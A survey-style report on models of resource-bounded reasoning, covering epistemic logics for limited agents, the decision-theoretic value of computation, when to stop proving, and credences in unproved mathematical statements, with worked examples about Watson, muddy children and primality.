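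In Solaki's logic, a child considers some ordinary worlds and some impossible ones. An impossible world is a list of sentences that may lack some of its own consequences, although it can't contain both a sentence and its negation. The child knows whatever is true at all the worlds she considers. When she applies a rule, each impossible world that contains the premises gains the conclusion, and she stops considering any that contains the conclusion's negation.

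The truth clause for an inference has three conditions. Let c(ρ) be the cost of rule ρ and cp the agent's remaining resources, with one number for each resource. "After the agent applies ρ, φ is true" holds at world w of model M if and only if:

- cp ≥ c(ρ) for every resource, so the agent can pay;
- ρ is available at w, meaning the agent recognises it as a rule that preserves truth;
- φ is true at w in the updated model, where the agent has cp − c(ρ) left.

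Child a begins with 5 units of time and 7 of memory. She knows that if she is clean, b will not answer no, and she knows that b answered no. She plans to use transposition to infer that if b answers no, she is not clean, and then apply modus ponens.

| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Resources at the start | 5 | 7 |
| Cost of transposition | 5 | 2 |
| Resources left | 0 | 5 |
| Cost of modus ponens | 2 | 2 |

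She has enough time and memory to apply transposition, so she learns that if b answered no, she is muddy. She can't apply modus ponens, because she has enough memory but no time. Two more units of time would have been enough. Like Nadia, she therefore knows a conditional and its first half but not its second half, and here the logic gives a reason for it.

The child might also have managed with modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". With it, she could get from her two starting facts to "I am muddy" in a single step. Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* gives an example of someone who has enough resources to use modus ponens but not modus tollens, which psychologists have found to be harder. Some psychologists also doubt that modus tollens is a basic rule, so a reasoner may have to learn it. Solaki's logic includes operations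 for learning and forgetting rules, so what a person can work out depends on which rules she has as well as on her resources.

In Solaki's model, the resources used by each inference are added up, so an agent who has enough resources for a set of inferences in one order has enough for them in any other order that has the premises ready in time. Order therefore matters less than Solaki suggests when she says that the point at which an agent runs out of resources depends on the kind and order of the inferences as well as their number. As with Watson's shifts, order decides which conclusions the agent has reached if she is interrupted.

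Solaki's treatment of memory is less convincing, because each inference uses up memory permanently, just as it uses up time. With 7 units of memory and rules that use 2 each, the child could make only three inferences, however long her father waited. A real child can forget the details of a finished step and reuse the space. Both of Solaki's numbers act as attention budgets, and neither limits how many sentences can be salient at once.

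The model can also account for the effort of taking in information from outside. In an "effortful announcement", the agent is told that something is true and uses resources to take it in. Watson's note is an example. If he has 3 units of time, and reading the note takes 1 while the proof takes thousands, he can learn the answer from the note but not by reasoning. The logic assigns no value to survival, so it can't be used to show that he should look. *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021) extends the approach to groups, which use resources both to share what their members know and to draw conclusions from it.

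All these values are illustrative. Solaki leaves the real ones to psychologists, who have some evidence about which rules are harder than others but haven't agreed on a value for each rule.

### Counting steps and counting cases

In Bjerring and Skipper's 2018 account, a competent agent can come to believe whatever follows from her beliefs within n steps of reasoning. Every step counts the same, so the account doesn't need to specify the resources each rule uses. Child a would reach her conclusion with n = 2 but not with n = 1. Solaki rightly objects that nothing in the account determines n or explains why reasoning stops there. But her own model needs a starting stock of resources and the amount each rule uses, and nobody has measured these either. Step counting is the special case of her model in which there is one resource and every rule uses one unit of it. Specifying different amounts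 for different rules becomes useful when two chains of the same length differ in difficulty.

Klassen and colleagues measure something else, the number of suppositions an agent has to make, one inside another. They define a series of belief levels, beginning with level 0. At that level, the agent can read off what a single piece of information says, join conclusions with "and", and use settled facts to strike out alternatives. For example, if she has been told that Cal or Dee is in and that Dee is out, she can conclude that Cal is in. For higher levels, the main rule is that a sentence is in level k if there is some atomic sentence p such that:

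- the sentence is in level k − 1 once the agent supposes p, and
- it is also in level k − 1 once she supposes not-p.

Suppose someone tells her three things: Ann or Bob is in; if Ann is in, the office is open; and if Bob is in, the office is open. None of these establishes a simple fact, so "the office is open" is not in level 0. She can reach it at level 1 by considering two cases. If Ann is in, the office is open. If Ann is out, Bob must be in, so the office is open.

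This measure ranks problems very differently from a count of steps. Maria's conclusion that Ann is in belongs to level 0, because Dee's absence determines where Cal is, which determines where Bob is, and so where Ann is. A chain of the same kind with four hundred links would also be at level 0. Moriarty's contradiction D is harder by this measure, because Watson can reject it only at level 2. He has to consider the cases where it is sunny and where it is not, and split the sunny case into windy and not windy. But no logical truth about just the sun and the wind can be above level 2, however long it is.

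Klassen and colleagues prove that each level includes the ones below it and that everything in the levels follows from the agent's information. If that information is finite, every consequence of it appears at some level, so an agent allowed unlimited effort would be omniscient. They also prove that, for any fixed level, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a sentence belongs to it, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This guarantee requires each premise to be written as a list of alternatives, and rewriting a long premise in that form can take exponential time. Klassen and colleagues reply that a practical database often contains many short facts.

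The level has to be fixed because the number of combinations to try grows quickly with each level. With 100 atomic sentences, there are 200 suppositions to try at level 1, about 40,000 combinations at level 2 and about 8 million at level 3. The levels are therefore a good guide to how much work a computer has to do, but a worse guide to Maria's work, since she would need a long time to follow four hundred easy links. Klassen and colleagues say that their logic still has to be compared with how people perform.

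### Planning with attention that runs out

If attention is scarce, an agent may need to plan how to use it. *Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2021) adapts dynamic epistemic logic for this purpose. Each agent has a whole number of units of attention. An action consists of a source of information and a question that each agent puts to it. If an agent has enough attention for her question, she learns the answer and her attention falls by the amount the question requires. If she doesn't have enough, she learns nothing from asking and loses all her remaining attention. This is harsher than Solaki's rule, under which an agent can't begin an inference that she lacks the resources for.

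In one example, an agent has 15 units of attention and wants to know whether theorems p and q are true. Proving either one takes 10 units, and looking up whether p implies q takes 5. Proving "p and q" together takes 20, so if she tries that, she runs out of attention and learns nothing. If she proves p first, she has 5 units left to look up the implication, and she then knows q as well. That last inference uses no attention, because agents in this logic know every consequence of what they have learned. The model also treats a proof as the answer to a question about an ordinary fact, so it represents how much attention a proof takes but not the reasoning in it.

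Belardinelli and Rendsvig then study the plan-existence problem, which is to decide whether any finite sequence of actions achieves a goal, given a starting state and a finite list of available actions. The goal may concern several agents, for instance that Ann knows a fact and Bob doesn't know that she knows it. They prove that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A computer could test every plan with one action, then every plan with two, and so on. This search will find a plan that works if there is one, but otherwise it may run forever, because longer plans can keep producing new arrangements of who knows what about whom.

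A proof that depends on exhaustion shows that the problem becomes decidable for No Free Lunch actions, which meet two conditions. First, an agent can't distinguish an action's possible outcomes unless she attends to a question that separates them. Second, every real question costs at least one unit.

1. The agents start with a finite amount of attention, and each paid question uses some of it. In any sequence of actions, there must come a point after which nobody spends any more.
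2. From then on, an action can only announce background information that is the same for everyone. Such an announcement either rules out some of the remaining possible worlds or changes nothing.
3. There are finitely many worlds, so the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. After that, no further action makes a difference.

Every sequence of actions therefore stalls, and since the list of actions is finite, there are only finitely many plans to check. If agents could learn without spending attention, the second step of the proof would fail, because different agents could keep learning different things after they had stopped spending attention, and there might be no last useful action.

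Earlier work had shown that the ordinary planning problem, with actions that change only what agents know, is decidable for a single agent and undecidable for two or more. Planning is therefore decidable for a lone reasoner such as Watson even without exhaustion. A decidable problem can still take a lot of computation, however. Belardinelli and Rendsvig expect the restricted problem to be NP-complete, which would mean that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their model counts the effort agents spend on questions but not the effort of searching for the plan.

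### Connecting a few facts at a time

Of these models, only active logic, through its focus, limits how many premises a reasoner can combine at once. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026), a working paper posted on Robert Akerlof's website in July 2026, builds an economic theory around that limit. Its agents have all the facts they need and can store any number of them, but can use at most L facts in any one thought, where L represents capacity.

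The paper's main example is Mr. Green, who has a capital gain of $400,000 and can take it this year or next. His other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax is 30 per cent of income plus 15 per cent of the gain. The minimum tax is 25 per cent of the amount by which income and gain together exceed $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger. If he sells this year, he pays $100,000 this year and $60,000 next year. If he waits, he pays $30,000 this year and $125,000 next year. Waiting saves him $5,000, but few people would see this from the list of rules and figures.

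In the model, a thought consists of a conjecture and up to L known facts. If the facts entail the conjecture, Mr. Green adds it to his knowledge and can use it later as a single fact. He can store a conclusion only if he has the concepts needed to express it, such as "the amount subject to the minimum tax".

Akerlof and colleagues prove a formula for the fewest thoughts a conclusion requires if every concept is available. Let s be the smallest number of starting facts that entail the conclusion. A thought replaces up to L facts with one, so it reduces the number still to be combined by at most L − 1. Mr. Green has to get from s facts down to one, a reduction of s − 1, so he needs (s − 1)/(L − 1) thoughts, rounded up, with a minimum of one. His decision rests on eleven facts, which gives these results:

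| Facts he can combine at once | Fewest thoughts needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 |

With L = 1, he can learn only what one of his facts implies by itself. With L = 2 and enough concepts, he can eventually reach every conclusion that his facts entail, though it may take a very long time. A lack of concepts slows him down or stops him. For example, the tax he would owe this year if he sold now depends on ten facts. With L = 5, he needs at least three thoughts to work it out if he has every concept, and four if he has only the basic quantities and rules.

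The formula explains better than the access tables why combining seven or eight facts is harder than combining two or three, because it needs only one number about the reasoner. With L = 4, three facts take one thought and eight take three. The formula also explains why rejecting a loan application is easier than approving it when approval requires passing every check, since one failed check is enough to reject it.

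But the formula counts only the facts that go into a thought and ignores the difficulty of the inference. A thought with two premises can yield any of their consequences, so deriving a remote theorem counts as no harder than modus ponens. Maria could get from A₁ to "Ann is in" in one thought, because A₁ is a single fact. The model can't represent Watson's problem, because a "feature", its term for something an agent can learn, must be false in at least one possible state of the world, and logical truths are true in all of them. Akerlof and colleagues defend the simplification by comparing the mind to a computer whose processor executes even an elaborate instruction at once and spends most of its time waiting for inputs. That seems fair for Mr. Green's arithmetic, but not for mathematics, where someone can have both premises in mind for years and still miss what follows.

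The second half of the theory allows people to jump to conclusions. They accept a conjecture if it fits the facts in mind well enough, even if those facts don't entail it. Write N(X) for the number of possible states of the world in which X is true. If D stands for the facts in mind and φ for the conjecture, then

fit = 1 − log[N(D)/N(D and φ)] / log[N(all states)/N(φ)].

The fit is 1 if D entails φ, and 0 if D has no bearing on it. Suppose Mr. Stitch is comparing two suits, each rated from 1 to 10 on price and on quality, and wants the higher total. On price, the first suit scores 10 and the second 2. If he considers only those two ratings, the quality ratings could be any of 100 pairs, and the first suit is at least as good overall in 99 of them. The fit of "the first suit is at least as good" is about 0.98. If his threshold for accepting a conjecture is 0.9, he buys the first suit without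 checking the quality ratings.

These jumps can produce errors that always go the same way. Akerlof and colleagues give an example with five attributes:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 28 |
| Second suit | 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 29 |

The second suit is slightly better. But if Mr. Stitch can consider only two ratings at a time, the best fit he can find is 0.75 for the first suit, from the first column, and 0.55 for the second, from the third column. If the threshold lies between those figures, he can only conclude in favour of the first suit, even though it is worse. The first suit's advantage is concentrated in one column, so he can consider it all at once, while the second suit's advantages are spread over four.

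He can also end up with beliefs that contradict each other. He might decide from one attribute that suit 1 beats suit 2, from another that 2 beats 3, and from a third that 3 beats 1. If he rechecks one of these beliefs against the other two, he will notice the conflict. But he can miss a cycle of four suits, because he can compare a belief with only two others at a time, and any three of the four beliefs are consistent. This limit can also explain Magellan's inconsistent beliefs about the streets without separate fragments. Since only three beliefs are involved there, though, Magellan would discover the problem if he happened to think of all three together.

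### Which affordable step to take

Knowing which inferences an agent has the resources to make doesn't settle which ones it should make. Child a has 5 units of time, and she could use them to turn round some other conditional that has nothing to do with mud. Solaki's logic describes the result of either choice but doesn't rank them. Bjerring and Skipper's agent can reach a conclusion if some n steps lead there, and Klassen and colleagues' agent can reach it if some atomic sentence is the right one to suppose. In the office example, the agent reaches the conclusion at once by supposing that Ann is in, but not by supposing that it is raining. Klassen and colleagues' definition requires only that a useful supposition exists, and they leave it to another mechanism to decide how much effort a problem deserves.

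Akerlof and colleagues explicitly take no view on which thought occurs to a person, apart from a later assumption that some powerful facts tend to come to mind. Their step counts are therefore minimums for someone who never has an irrelevant thought. Suppose Mr. Green knows 1,000 things besides his eleven facts about tax and can combine two facts at a time. He could start with any of 510,555 pairs, and only 55 of them consist of two facts about his tax. If he picked pairs at random, he would hit on one of those about once in 9,300 attempts, and he needs ten useful thoughts in a row to finish in the minimum time.

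Belardinelli and Rendsvig come closest to a theory of choice, since their plans specify which question to ask next. But a plan only has to reach a goal that someone has already set, and their model provides no way to compare plans that settle different questions. The agent in their example wanted to know about p and q. With only 5 units of attention, she could have looked up the implication but proved neither theorem, and the model can't be used to judge whether looking it up would have been worthwhile.

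## Choosing what to think about next

To compare thoughts that lead to different conclusions, an agent needs some idea of what each conclusion would be worth to it. Elga and Rayo get this from ordinary decision theory. When Moriarty's associate offers Watson the £5 bet, Watson can accept, decline, or think first, and he can think in several ways, such as by attending to S and ¬W or to L and R. Elga and Rayo treat each way of thinking as an act like any other. Under the fragmented choice rule, Watson should attend to whatever has the highest expected utility according to his present row.

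Suppose he is halfway through the sentence. He could look at a new part, return to one he has already looked at, or dwell on a pleasant childhood memory. Elga and Rayo conclude that he should look at a new part if his row makes it very likely that only this option will bring new logical insight, and he cares enough about the money.

Savage's bettor of 1967 had to decide whether the digit of π was worth computing. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson showed in 1968 that decision theory can settle such choices. He borrowed from the theory of the value of information, which estimates in advance how much a piece of evidence would improve a decision. In the same year, I. J. Good independently proposed that a chess program could use this idea to control its search. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that find the best way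 to deliberate before they act.

### The value of a computation

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to programs that play board games. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the definition of a computation's value that they used in 1991. It is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved.

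This is hard to calculate, because the agent has to know the best way to continue. Russell and Wefald therefore assumed that the agent will act immediately after the next computation. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a now, U′(a) its expected utility after the computation, and k the cost of the computation. Then

one-step value = E[highest U′(a)] − highest U(a) − k,

where E is the average over the results that the computation might have. If the same action will come out best whatever the result, the first two terms are equal and the agent simply loses k. So a computation can have a positive one-step value only if one of its possible results would change what the agent does.

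Russell and Wefald tested the formula in a program that played the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, although both evaluated positions the same way and theirs examined significantly fewer of them. But they also showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general.

### Watson one step ahead and seven steps ahead

Watson's bet shows why. The figures are this report's own calculation. Suppose each attention shift costs Watson 30p, he expects to need seven shifts to settle whether D is true, and he gives D a probability of 1/2.

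| | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accept at once | 1/2 × £100 − £5 = £45 |
| Settle the question, then accept only if D is true | 1/2 × £95 + 1/2 × £0 = £47.50 |
| Value of thinking | £47.50 − £45 = £2.50 |
| Cost of seven shifts | 7 × £0.30 = £2.10 |
| Net gain | £0.40 |

He should therefore think it through. Since D is in fact false, he loses £2.10 instead of £5, which leaves him £2.90 better off than accepting at once. If D had been true, he would have won the bet anyway, and thinking would have left him £2.10 worse off. The average of these two differences is the 40p in the table.

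If Watson looks only one step ahead, he never starts thinking. His credence in D stays high enough for him to accept the bet until the seventh shift, so each of the first six shifts has a one-step value of −30p. If someone else paid for those six, he would choose to make the seventh. With an attention budget of only six shifts, thinking is worth nothing to him, and by his own estimate he should accept the bet immediately.

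Elga and Rayo's reason for attending to a new part of the sentence, that it will probably bring new insight, is therefore incomplete. An insight is worth money to Watson only if it eventually changes whether he bets, so he should pay for the early shifts only if he is likely to finish. Suppose he might make six shifts and then drift off into the childhood memory. The first six shifts cost £1.80 and the seventh would gain him £2.20, so he should start only if he is at least 82 per cent sure (1.80/2.20) that he won't drift off.

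The value of thinking also depends on how confident Watson already is in D. If his credence in D is p, and p is at least 1/20, accepting at once is worth 100p − 5 pounds and settling the question first is worth 95p pounds, so thinking is worth the difference, 5(1 − p) pounds. At a credence of 0.9 that is only 50 pence, and above 0.58 it is less than the £2.10 that thinking costs. If Watson were fairly sure that D was true, he would have no reason to examine it, and he would accept and lose his £5.

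### Planning a sequence of computations

Hay and colleagues drop the one-step assumption and describe deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The agent's state is the list of results it has obtained so far. In each state it can either perform another computation, which reduces its utility by c, or stop and take the action that then looks best. A policy specifies what to do in every state. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the action the agent finally takes, minus c times the expected number of computations it performs.

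In one example, a program chooses between two actions, such as two moves in a game. The first move wins half of the time. The second wins either one third or two thirds of the time, and the program assigns these two rates equal probability. Each computation simulates one game with the second move.

Suppose the first simulated game is a win, so the second move now looks better. One more game can't reverse this, because a loss would only make the two moves look equal again. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stops. But two losses in a row would change the choice, so if simulations take little enough compute, the best policy is to continue.

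At a suitable cost, the best policy is to continue until wins and losses differ by two. Whenever the score is level, there is a 4/9 chance that it will be level again two games later. (Hay and colleagues give the chance as 1/3, but one win and one loss in either order have a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) So no number of games guarantees that the program will have stopped. The total cost can even exceed the value of the decision, because past costs don't affect whether the next game is worthwhile.

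Hay and colleagues prove, however, that the expected number of computations under the best policy is never more than the value of knowing the whole truth divided by the cost of one computation. For Watson this bound is £2.50 ÷ £0.30, or about 8.3 shifts, which allows the seven he needs. At £0.40 a shift it would be 6.25, and he could tell without further planning that a train of seven shifts was too expensive. They also prove that whenever an agent that looks only one step ahead would go on thinking, continuing is also the best policy, so such an agent can stop too early but never too late.

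It might seem that an agent could give each possible thought a score and always choose the highest. Hay and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. In their example, an agent has to choose one of three options. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and in each case the two values are equally likely. The value of option C is known. For 0.2, the agent can find out exactly what A is worth, and for another 0.2 it can do the same for B. If it continues in the best way after its first step, its expected results are as follows:

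| Value of C | Choose at once | Examine A first | Examine B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The agent should examine A first if C is worth 0, and B first if C is worth 1, even though A and B are the same in both cases. When C is worth 1, the agent has something good to fall back on if B turns out badly, so learning that B is bad is more useful. The best option to examine first can therefore depend on the value of an option the agent isn't examining.

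Finding the best policy can take a lot of computation. Hay and colleagues suggest a compromise, the "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of computations as long as they all concern the same option. In a test with 25 options, it did significantly better than the other methods they tried. The one-step policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. The blinkered policy would work well for Watson, because only one of his options, accepting, depends on D. Hay and colleagues also gave a Go program a rule based on estimates of the value of further simulations. On a small board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, the program won 64 per cent of its games against the standard method.

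*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) keeps the framework of *Learning to select computations*, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and a policy matches each belief state with the next computation. The 2020 paper uses this framework to describe decision strategies, which differ in the computations they include and in how each result affects what comes next. Psychologists have also used the framework to model human planning.

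### When to stop looking for a proof

*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) shows how an unfinished proof can guide a decision, even though a proof seems to produce nothing until it is finished, unlike a simulated game, which produces a sample.

Their program tests whether a conclusion follows from premises by assuming the premises and the negation of the conclusion. It writes these assumptions as a list of clauses, each offering alternatives, such as "p or not-q or r". A path takes one alternative from each clause, and it is closed if it includes both a sentence and its negation. If every path is closed, the assumptions can't all be true, so the conclusion follows. A single open path shows that the conclusion does not follow.

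The program therefore looks for an open path, and the longer it searches without finding one, the more likely it is that there are none. Let w be the claim that the conclusion follows, and let S be the fact that the program has searched a certain share of the paths and found none open. If w is true, S is certain to occur, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(w | S) = P(w) / [P(w) + P(S | not-w) × (1 − P(w))].

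Horvitz and Klein estimated these probabilities by running the program on 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three alternatives. Thirty per cent of the problems had no open path, so P(w) = 0.3. In about a fifth of the others, the program searched 40 per cent of the paths without finding an open one. At that point, its credence in the conclusion should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.68. When the program reordered the alternatives in each clause before searching, it was more likely to have found an open path by then if one existed. Failing to find one was therefore stronger evidence for the conclusion, and the figure rose to 0.84.

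The program can then compare acting now with searching further. Suppose that relying on the conclusion is worth 100 if it follows and −100 if it doesn't, and that holding back is worth 0. At a credence of 0.3, the program should hold back. Checking one more path out of some 3.5 billion won't raise its credence above 0.5, so searching has no value in a one-step calculation. If the program instead plans to search 40 per cent of the paths, it has a 44 per cent chance of finding no open path, in which case relying on the conclusion would be worth about 36. The plan is therefore worth about 16, before accounting for the computation it takes.

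Horvitz and Klein warn that a one-step calculation can miss such gains, and they give a formula for any number of further paths. For each point where the program might find an open path, the formula multiplies the probability of stopping there by the value of the best action there. It adds these products to the corresponding figure for finding no open path, then subtracts the value of acting now. Delay can reduce any of these values.

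The method requires knowing what share of the search is complete. Horvitz and Klein point out that this is difficult in first-order logic, where the number of paths can keep growing during the search. Their test problems contained only four atomic sentences, so a truth table with sixteen rows would have settled any of them. The prior of 0.3 came from hundreds of problems of the same type, whereas Watson has only one sentence from Moriarty.

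### Whether free thinking can do harm

Good also proved a theorem about information that costs nothing. Suppose an agent can find out which of several findings E₁, …, Eₙ is true before it chooses, and exactly one of them must be. Its expected utility is then

P(E₁) × (value of the best option given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × (value of the best option given Eₙ).

If the agent chooses without finding out, its expected utility is the same sum with a single option in every term. This can't be higher than the expected utility of finding out first, because an agent that finds out could still take that option in every case. So free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. For example, Watson's expected payoff is £47.50 after finding out whether D is true, and £45 without finding out.

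The theorem's proof requires a list of exclusive findings, each with a probability, and the agent's present credence must equal the average of the credences it might have afterwards. Elga and Rayo's rule for thinking doesn't guarantee either condition. Their obviousness function assigns one batch of logical information to each choice condition, so when Watson attends to L and R, only one result is possible. The theorem therefore doesn't show that, under their rule, the time and effort thinking takes are the only reasons not to do it.

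In the coin-toss model, a free thought can be harmful by Watson's own estimate. If the bet is priced at £30, accepting is worth £20 at his initial credence of 1/2. If he attends to L and R, his credence is sure to fall to 1/4, which makes accepting worth −£5, so he declines. Judged by the row he started with, the free attention shift has lost him £20. Since D is false, he is lucky to have declined. But if L and R had been two complicated logical truths, his credence would have fallen in the same way and he would have given up a guaranteed £70.

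Watson can restore the theorem by treating it as an open question whether D is true exactly when L and R both are. His first row gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each. "Yes" would lower his credence in D to 1/4 and "no" would raise it to 3/4, which average 1/2, as the theorem requires. He would decline after "yes" and accept after "no", so his expected payoff after the shift would be 1/2 × £0 + 1/2 × £45 = £22.50, which is more than £20. But the whole £22.50 comes from the "no" answer, which nobody who understands "and" could reach, because D is the conjunction of L and R.

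Horvitz and Klein's program doesn't have this problem. Whether it will find an open path in the next million is an ordinary uncertain event, and it can estimate the probability from earlier searches. Before it starts, the program has a 44 per cent chance of reaching a credence of 0.68 and a 56 per cent chance of finding an open path and dropping to 0, which average to its starting credence of 0.3. A person could treat her own thinking in the same way by asking how often she has found a mistake in arguments like this one. Good's theorem therefore applies to logic when the agent can estimate from experience what it will find by thinking.

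Experience helps less with a discovery the agent couldn't have described beforehand. Frege could have assigned some probability to his system containing a contradiction, but he couldn't have worked out what he would do if Russell's set produced one, because he hadn't thought of that set.

### Deciding how to decide

Watson expects to gain only 40p from thinking about D, and deciding whether to think about it may also cost him money. If that decision takes two shifts, it costs 60p, and he would do better either to accept at once or to start on D without asking whether he should. He could first consider whether the question is worth asking, but that takes effort too, and so on without end. Elga and Rayo say that the title of a 1991 paper by the economist Barton Lipman, "How to Decide How to Decide How to...", captures this threat of a regress well.

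The regress would be a problem even if deciding were cheap. Suppose that each level of decision costs a tenth of the level below it. The whole series would cost £2.10 + £0.21 + £0.021 and so on, which comes to about £2.33, less than the £2.50 that thinking is worth. But Watson would have to finish deciding at every level before he could start on D, and he could not begin at the highest level because there isn't one.

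Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent must pick an option without weighing the pros and cons of the process that led to it. They reply that the theorist, not Watson, draws up the access table and calculates the expected utilities. The fragmented choice rule is a test of Watson's choice, and he can pass it without multiplying any probabilities. Elga and Rayo also need this interpretation because Watson must be able to choose to attend to a sentence that isn't yet salient, and he couldn't calculate the value of doing so without first bringing the sentence to mind.

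This ends the regress for someone who wants to judge Watson's choice from outside, but it doesn't explain how a bounded agent could regularly choose well. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that selecting the best deliberation may itself take an enormous amount of computation, and that Good's own procedure for chess was nearly practical but far from optimal. It also discusses a different standard, which Russell and Wefald called bounded optimality. An agent meets this standard if its program is the best one for its environment that its machinery can run. The designer can then do most of the weighing in advance. The designer also has to decide when to stop designing, but can spread that effort over every decision the program will ever make. Watson could similarly make a habit of examining any bet that a stranger offers him, so that he would not have to decide each time whether the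 bet deserved his attention.

### What the agent ought to have had in mind

An agent that passes Elga and Rayo's test every time may still be open to criticism. In Egan's example of the forgotten school run, Egan maximises expected utility by the row that guides him but is still at fault. He makes the same point about values. Someone who thinks only of how delicious a cake is, and not of her health, maximises expected utility by eating it, but she has judged it by the wrong values.

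The value of thinking accounts for some of these cases. Suppose that glancing at his diary has a disutility of 1 for the parent, that leaving his children at school has a disutility of 200, and that he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that he has forgotten something that serious. Looking then has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 200 = 4, which is greater than 1, so the rule requires him to look, and he is at fault even by the row that guides him. The rule applies even if he doesn't have the promise in mind, because he needs only a general suspicion that he forgets things.

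If the parent puts the probability at one in a thousand, looking is worth only 0.2 and the rule excuses him. Egan's objection still applies, since the parent did make the promise and ought to remember it. We could instead judge him by a different row, such as the one that guided him at breakfast when he made the promise. But then we would also have to condemn Sam for leaving the crossword blank, since he too has a row that contains the answer, and that seems too harsh.

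The parent, however, could easily have made sure that the promise would come to mind. At breakfast he knew that he would be absorbed in his work by the afternoon, and he could have set an alarm with almost no effort. Setting it had a high expected utility according to the row that guided him then, so under the fragmented choice rule he did make a mistake, several hours before the one that Egan describes. Sam had no similar opportunity, because he had no reason to expect that he would need a word ending in MT.

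This doesn't cover every case. A parent who was certain at breakfast that he would remember had no reason to set an alarm. His certainty may have been unreasonable, but the fragmented choice rule takes the probabilities in each row as given, so it gives no grounds for criticising that certainty. Nor does it help with the cake if the person never cared enough about her health to do anything that would remind her of it. Criticising these people requires standards for the probabilities and values themselves, including how much confidence an agent should have in things it has not yet thought through.

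## What to believe about consequences not yet examined

Savage's bettor needs some credence in a statement she has not worked out before she can price a bet on a remote digit of π or judge whether the digit is worth computing. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed standards for such credences and for how they should change as the agent learns more of the relevant facts.

### Coherence among the facts an agent knows

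A traditional argument for the probability axioms is that an agent who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. A bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, which each look fair by her credences but together lose whatever happens. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker can do this just by knowing a logical fact that the agent does not. Suppose she pays 90p for a ticket worth £1 if 994,009 is prime. She is certain to lose her 90p because the number equals 997 × 997, but this seems to show only that she hasn't found the factors.

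Hacking's solution in 1967 was to change what counts as possible. In his sense, an outcome is possible for a person if she does not know that it is false, and her credences have to be coherent only over the outcomes that are possible for her. The bettor hasn't tried dividing by 997, so it is still possible for her that the number is prime. The demands on her grow as she reasons. For example, once she knows that two statements exclude each other, her credences in them may not add up to more than 1.

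In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman instead requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences, much as local coherence in an access table covers only salient sentences and their direct combinations. The bettor's set might contain "994,009 is prime" and "3 divides 994,009". She needs no credence in "997 × 997 = 994,009" until that sentence enters the set.

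Neither proposal determines what her initial credence should be. A credence of 0.01 that the number is prime can be coherent in both senses, and so can a credence of 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that requiring coherence only for implications the agent has proved leaves open what she should believe before she proves them.

### A credence in a number being prime

Frequencies can be a starting point. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln(n) whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 994,009 that is about one in 13.8, so judging by the number's size alone, the bettor should have a credence of about 0.07 that it is prime.

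She then tries dividing the number by small primes. A prime of this size passes every such test, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that her number is prime is 0.07 divided by the share of numbers of this size that pass.

| Primes she has tried, none of which divides 994,009 | Share of numbers this size that pass | Credence that it is prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
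| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| All 25 primes below 100 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| All 167 primes below 997 | 0.07 | almost 1 |

The next division, by 997, leaves no remainder, so her credence that the number is prime falls to 0. Each of her earlier credences was reasonable, because it roughly matched the share of primes among numbers that pass the same tests. But each of the 167 earlier tests moved her credence further from the truth about this number.

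If she had happened to write 994,009 as 1,000,000 − 6,000 + 9, she might have recognised (1,000 − 3)² and seen at once that the number is not prime, without considering how common primes are. The right credence therefore depends on which facts she has in mind as well as on how long she has worked. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved statements. He comments that some subjectivity would remain in what Doron Zeilberger calls "semi-rigorous proofs", which establish a theorem only with high probability.

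### A market in unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues impose a weaker condition than coherence on credences, and require the agent to learn from its record. Every day, without end, their reasoner revises its credences by giving each sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

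A prover releases a growing list of theorems. By day n, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the reasoner's goal is to predict which statements the prover will prove or disprove, well before it does so.

Traders test the prices. A trader is a strategy that turns the day's number and all the prices so far into a list of buy and sell orders. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

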